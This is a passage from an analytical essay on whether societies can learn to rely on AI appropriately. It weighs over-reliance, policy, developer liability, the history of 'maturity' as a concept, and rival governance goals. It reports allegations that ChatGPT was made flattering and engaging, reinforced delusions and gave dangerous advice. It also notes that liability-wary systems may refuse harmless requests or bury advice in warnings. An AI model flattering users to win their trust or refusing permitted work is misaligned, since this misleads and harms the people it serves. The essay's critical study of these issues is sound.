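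There are some general reasons to fear over-reliance more than under-reliance. When millions of people use one system, its mistakes reach them all at once, while people who reject good advice mostly do so individually. Rejection is also easier to reverse, because a hospital can still adopt a system a year late but can't quickly get back specialists it has let go.

On the other hand, patients may die during that year of waiting, and officials have little reason to notice. An official can expect an inquiry after approving a system that kills ten people, but will probably never hear about the hundred people a blocked system would have saved. Caution about over-reliance is often justified, but institutions are therefore likely to overdo it unless someone makes them estimate the harm caused by refusing a system. A hospital could, for instance, state publicly how many false alarms it would accept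 to find one more cancer.

### Whether better systems would be enough

The best argument for leaving it to engineers to solve the problem of people trusting AI too much or too little is partly right. If a system made no mistakes, nobody could accept a wrong answer from it, and people who rejected its advice would presumably start to accept it once they saw how well the system worked.

Haritz and colleagues reply that if nobody understood a system, people would either accept it blindly or reject it entirely, even if it were perfectly safe. Only the point about rejection holds. Rejecting such a system would be a loss, but blindly accepting a system that never errs leads to no wrong decisions.

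Real systems keep making some mistakes, and the number of errors can rise even as the error rate falls. The AI doctor that ten million people consult once a month makes 200,000 errors a month, an error rate of 2%. If a better version gets only 0.2% of answers wrong but people ask it 200 million questions a month, it makes 400,000. People may also be less prepared for the errors that remain. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes a "calibration debt", in which a run of good results increases people's reliance on a system faster than its quality justifies, and severe failures are too rare to reduce that reliance.

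Biswas's simulation supports both sides of the argument. On hard tasks, a better AI raised accuracy from 52% to 84%, a larger gain than most training courses could produce. But the gap between what people achieved and what they could have achieved with ideal choices also grew, from 0.17 to 0.44 on the model's scale, because they almost never relied on themselves when that would have been better.

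Working conditions affect how much people rely on AI, whichever system they use. Ibrahim and colleagues note that organisations which treat AI as authoritative encourage over-reliance, because staff conclude that checking is impossible or unnecessary. People also rely on AI to save time or get through their workload. An official with 300 files a day will approve most recommendations unread, and better software won't give them more time. Working conditions can also lead to under-reliance. Almog's remote workers ignored useful recommendations because the person evaluating them could see how much they used the AI.

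### Whether policy can change how people rely on AI

Governments have a poor record of changing people's habits by giving them information or advice. General warnings barely affect which AI answers people accept, and the evidence on teaching AI literacy is thin. A new duty to use AI responsibly may produce little besides paperwork certifying compliance.

Laws have changed some habits quickly, however. When Britain made front seat belts compulsory in 1983, use rose from about 40% to over 90%. Careful use of AI is harder to enforce, because police can see whether a driver is wearing a belt but nobody can see whether a doctor thought before clicking "accept". Policy is more likely to work on things an inspector can observe, such as how much time staff have for each case, whether they learn the outcomes and whether anyone tests them with planted errors.

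Over-reliance may also depend on what colleagues see each other do. When Biswas's simulated people could see others accepting AI answers unchecked, the over-reliance score rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. Making checking visible, or weakening the influence of others' unchecked use, reversed the rise. The model is built to make unchecked use more attractive the more neighbours do it, so the simulation is not evidence that real people copy each other in this way. The contrast with another result is more informative. When the simulated people only learned from each other's experience of how good the AI was, their opinions converged but average over-reliance hardly changed. A hospital could test the idea by showing some wards how often their colleagues check the AI's advice and giving other wards only information about its accuracy.

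This premise is therefore defensible only on a small scale. Policy can improve arrangements in particular offices, and experiments with feedback show that such changes can affect which outputs people accept, but nobody has shown that a government can do the same for a whole society.

### Whether the effort is worth it

Suppose the health ministry in the country with the AI doctor can afford one of two programmes. The first would get the developer to halve the error rate, preventing 100,000 wrong answers a month. The second would help clinics and patients catch three in ten errors, or 60,000 a month. The ministry should choose the first programme. If it later paid for the second too, that programme would catch only 30,000 a month, because only half the errors would remain.

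The order reverses if the developer can only reduce the error rate from 2% to 1.8%, which prevents 20,000 wrong answers, or if the ministry can't influence the developer at all. A small country has little power over how a foreign company trains its models, but it can decide how its own clinics use them. This difference in control is probably the best reason to spend money on maturity rather than on rival goals, and it applies more to most governments than to the few with leading AI companies on their territory.

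So the fourth premise can't be true in general. It holds when arrangements are bad, cheap to fix and under the government's control, but fails when a developer could remove the fault at its source. Some spending also makes the choice unnecessary, since a public test of the AI doctor shows clinics what to watch for and the developer what to repair.

### Whether the goal lets developers off

A company whose product misleads people could readily agree that the public should be more mature. The clearest current example of holding the developer responsible instead is a group of lawsuits against OpenAI, which the attorneys general of eight US states filed on 14 October 2026, each in their own state's courts. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that they accuse the company of violating consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving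 adults.

The eight states suing OpenAI argue that it engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states say ChatGPT then abuses this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violent attacks. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* adds that the complaints also allege that ChatGPT undermines critical thinking. The states want penalties and damages, and Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they also want court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

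OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" which many other AI products lack. It said that no system can be perfect and that it would keep adding to its safeguards, which include parental controls, break reminders and protections in the model itself. It also wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. Users under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian, and Levy reports OpenAI's figure that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. The states are most worried about the heaviest users, and an average gives little information about them.

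If the states are right, over-reliance was partly a result of design. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes the suits as aimed at that design. Teaching a 14-year-old to be vigilant would then mean asking her to resist something that professionals had built to win her over. Some of OpenAI's safeguards depend on families, since parental controls help only if parents switch them on and a break reminder helps only if the user takes the break. Protections in the model work without either. OpenAI has a point about rules for the whole industry, because a change to ChatGPT does nothing for people who use a rival, and that is a reason to extend the same duties to all developers.

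The law strengthens this objection. In many countries, a court can reduce an injured person's compensation if that person was careless. If every school taught that chatbots give bad medical advice, a company could argue that a user who followed such advice should have known better. A successful literacy programme could therefore reduce the compensation the company owes.

Legislators can prevent this by stating that public education does not reduce a developer's duties. They can also follow the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. If 50 million users each spend one minute a week guarding against a fault, together they spend more than 800,000 hours a week. A team that could remove the fault in 1,000 hours should do so. But some precautions are easier for the user to take, because she knows things the developer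 doesn't, such as that she is allergic to penicillin.

A society that left all the checking to users would not be mature on the working definition, but a politician who calls for maturity is unlikely to quote that definition. Even sympathetic writers can end up blaming nobody. Wang (2026), in *The missing layer of AI governance is the human one*, mentions chatbots that contributed to users' suicides while optimising for engagement. Wang describes the failure as one of judgement that nobody was in a position to exercise, rather than a broken rule, whereas the eight states say that OpenAI broke their laws.

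### Grown-up and childish peoples

Calling a society immature likens it to a child under guardianship, and Kant's use of that comparison should worry anyone who wants to revive it. In his essay on enlightenment, he writes that most of humankind, "including the entire fair sex", considers the step to maturity dangerous as well as difficult. Schulting's *Maturity, Freedom of Thought and Emancipation* also quotes notes from Kant's lectures, which divide people under guardianship into minors by age and minors by sex. According to the notes, women may not use their own reason in public matters and must rely on someone else's. In a 1798 book, Kant joked that a wife with enough to say for both herself and her husband in court could be called "over-mature".

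Schulting defends Kant by pointing out that the lecture notes say children *cannot* judge for themselves but women *are not allowed* to. On this reading, Kant was describing a restriction that society had imposed, and in the essay he blames guardians for keeping their charges timid. An ideal can also be valid for everyone even if its author applied it unfairly. But Schulting agrees with Kant that a woman is ultimately responsible for staying immature, which is hard to accept when the law kept her from acting on her own behalf.

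Colonial governments likewise treated whole peoples as immature. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), excluded "backward states of society" from the freedom he defended and compared their members to people under age. In 1919 the Covenant of the League of Nations placed former German and Ottoman territories under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations". The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty, in *Provincializing Europe* (2000), describes how such thinking put colonised peoples in an imaginary waiting room of history, where the answer to a demand for self-rule was "not yet". Critics of development make a related complaint that aid assumes all countries follow the same path, with rich countries ahead, and so treats a poor country that does something differently as merely behind.

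This could happen with AI. If an index ranked a country as immature, a company might offer to run its welfare system, and the government would look backward if it declined, even for good reasons. Amodei avoids ranking peoples when he calls all of humanity adolescent, but he does rank countries when he proposes denying advanced chips to some of them.

The working definition partly answers this objection, because it calls a society mature or immature about a particular task and so doesn't place whole countries on a single scale. The same country can handle tax software well and medical AI badly, and many of the failures have happened in rich countries, including Amsterdam's fraud detector and the invented citations in New York. A country can also choose which tasks to examine, appoint its own testers and compare itself with its own past. Outsiders who want to help could share test results without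 asking for control.

The word "maturity" still suggests growing up, and few people who are called immature will take it as a judgment about a particular task. Policymakers could drop the word and discuss whether a country's use of AI is well checked, because the argument doesn't depend on that comparison.

### A goal that anyone can claim

Maturity would be a hard goal to enforce. A regulator can fine a company for selling a nudification app, but could hardly fine a ministry for being immature in how it uses AI. Without a standard that institutions can fail, any of them could claim to be mature.

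Wang's article shows how attractive such a standard can be. Wang, who heads a company, argues that AI governance lacks a disciplined practice of human judgement, and offers one made up of nine habits, which she calls CALIBRATE. She bases it on two years of research and nearly a hundred conversations, and explains it in full in a forthcoming book. A shorter version for busy people has three questions: where a system should not be used, what data and assumptions it was built on, and what it is optimising for. These questions are sensible, and Wang stresses that they are no substitute for regulation. But any organisation can say that it asks them, and a clinician seeing a patient cannot find out whose data went into a risk score unless somebody has already done so.

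*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) gives a deeper reason why the goal is hard to define precisely. In its example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. An AI system correctly tells her that the left path is shorter. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She was right to trust the system's answer, but the better question may have been whether to wait, turn back or ask someone more experienced.

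Measures of appropriate reliance assume a known right answer, a stable standard for judging the system, and a fixed set of options. Benk and Sokol call problems that meet these conditions "small-world" and argue that many important decisions are "large-world", where people are still working out what they want and which choices they have. They make the same criticism of Guo and colleagues' calculations, which work only after someone has settled what the decision is about.

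Vague standards can still be useful in law. Courts have applied the duty to take "reasonable care" for generations, and thousands of cases have defined what it requires. Maturity has no such cases, so it would make a bad legal duty today. A legislature can instead use it as a reason for narrower duties that someone can check, such as publishing test results for every version, answering an appeal within 30 days or keeping a staffed counter. Officials can also meet these duties without serving their purpose, and any indicator can mislead, but an outsider at least has something specific to dispute. Anthropic, for example, had written down its reasons for claiming that a risk was low, so METR could challenge the claim.

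### When machines change faster than habits

If AI changes faster than a society can learn how much to trust it, making maturity a goal may only discourage people or lead them to pretend they have reached it. Suppose a health regulator takes six months to test a medical AI, and the developer replaces the model every four months. When the regulator publishes its findings, they describe a version that nobody uses any more. Clinicians' habits are even further out of date, because they take longer to form. AI systems are also becoming harder for people to oversee as they become more capable, which makes maturity harder to reach.

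The reply is that a society can often choose how quickly it adopts new versions. A hospital can keep using the version that passed its tests until the next one passes too. If the old version is right 96% of the time and the new one 98%, waiting six months means two avoidable errors in every 100 cases during that time. That harm is real, but the hospital knows how large it is. This works only if the developer keeps the old version available, so a hospital should insist on that before signing the contract.

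Slowing down does not help people who can't judge an output no matter how long they have. Drawing on work by Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit, Benk and Sokol point out that people can deal with uncertainty in ways other than handing the decision to an adviser, such as following fixed rules or taking small steps. For example, a city that can't evaluate an AI's plan for its bus network can try the plan on two routes and return to the old timetable if passengers complain.

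Using an AI may change what people want, and so change the standard by which they judge it. Passengers who have planned their days around a worse timetable for three years may say in a survey that they are satisfied. The city should therefore write down before the trial what would count as failure.

Small steps don't help with a decision that nobody can reverse. If people can neither check an output nor undo its effects, the only mature course is not to rely on it. A society can always abstain, so the goal remains achievable, but abstaining may not protect anyone if another country or company goes ahead. In that case a society's own good habits are not enough, and it needs rules that bind whoever builds the system.

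### Rival goals

Such rules serve a different goal of AI governance, one of several that compete with maturity for money and attention. These goals are easiest to compare in a single case, in which an AI system in a welfare office has wrongly stopped a woman's housing benefit.

| Goal | What it would mean for her |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy systems | The system makes this kind of error less often |
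| Developer duties | The supplier has to repair the fault and may owe her compensation |
| Individual rights | She can demand reasons and a decision by a person |
| Social resilience | A hardship fund or her neighbours cover the rent in the meantime |
| Maturity | The office finds out how often this happens and changes how it uses the system |

Making AI systems more trustworthy conflicts with maturity mainly because it reduces the attention people pay to errors. As errors become rarer, officials get less practice at spotting them, and a manager may treat a system's good certification as a reason to cut the staff who hear appeals. Engineers can serve both goals by making outputs easy to check. For example, if a system shows which payslip led it to stop someone's benefit, an official can see within a minute that the payslip belongs to someone else.

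Duties on developers can make the opposite error worse. A supplier that fears lawsuits may design a system that refuses harmless requests or buries good advice in warnings. The office may also relax because someone else is liable. But testers can't examine what a supplier hides, so a duty to disclose test results and incidents makes mature use easier. Duties on developers can also address dangers that users' habits can't contain, such as a model that helps people make weapons. Xinhua reports that some of the states suing OpenAI want something similar, a restriction on developing self-improving models unless the company can demonstrate that they are aligned with human values.

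Maturity conflicts more sharply with individual rights. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to have a machine alone make decisions that seriously affect them. Suppose tests show that a welfare office's AI makes half as many errors as its staff. That is a reason to rely on the AI, but a claimant may still insist on a person. The right should usually prevail, because the claimant bears the higher risk of error, though if thousands of claimants did the same, all of them would wait longer. In most other respects, rights support maturity, since appeals also reveal faults.

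Resilience is the capacity to absorb a shock, adapt and recover without giving up one's purposes. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) argues that people, communities and organisations can all learn it and that it should be the main human response to AI. The paper acknowledges that much of its evidence comes from research on digital stress in general. In one trial that did involve AI, a tool that suggested improvements helped volunteers on a peer-support platform write replies that expressed 19.6% more empathy, and the researchers found no sign of over-reliance.

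Resilience can work against maturity by hiding the damage. If the woman's neighbours always cover the rent, she may never complain, and the office will keep making the same mistake. A society that copes well may tolerate systems it should have rejected. Liu and colleagues partly address this concern, since they want training to supplement safeguards and fair labour practices, not replace them. They also want organisations to have fallback procedures. Here the two goals depend on each other, because an office that can no longer decide claims without its AI can't withdraw the system, even if it fails testing.

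Rights and duties have a practical advantage over resilience and maturity because a single person or state can go to court over them. But they are of limited use without the habits and institutions that maturity requires. In the earlier example of a welfare office that made about 200 wrong decisions, everyone had a right to appeal, but only 20 people used it.
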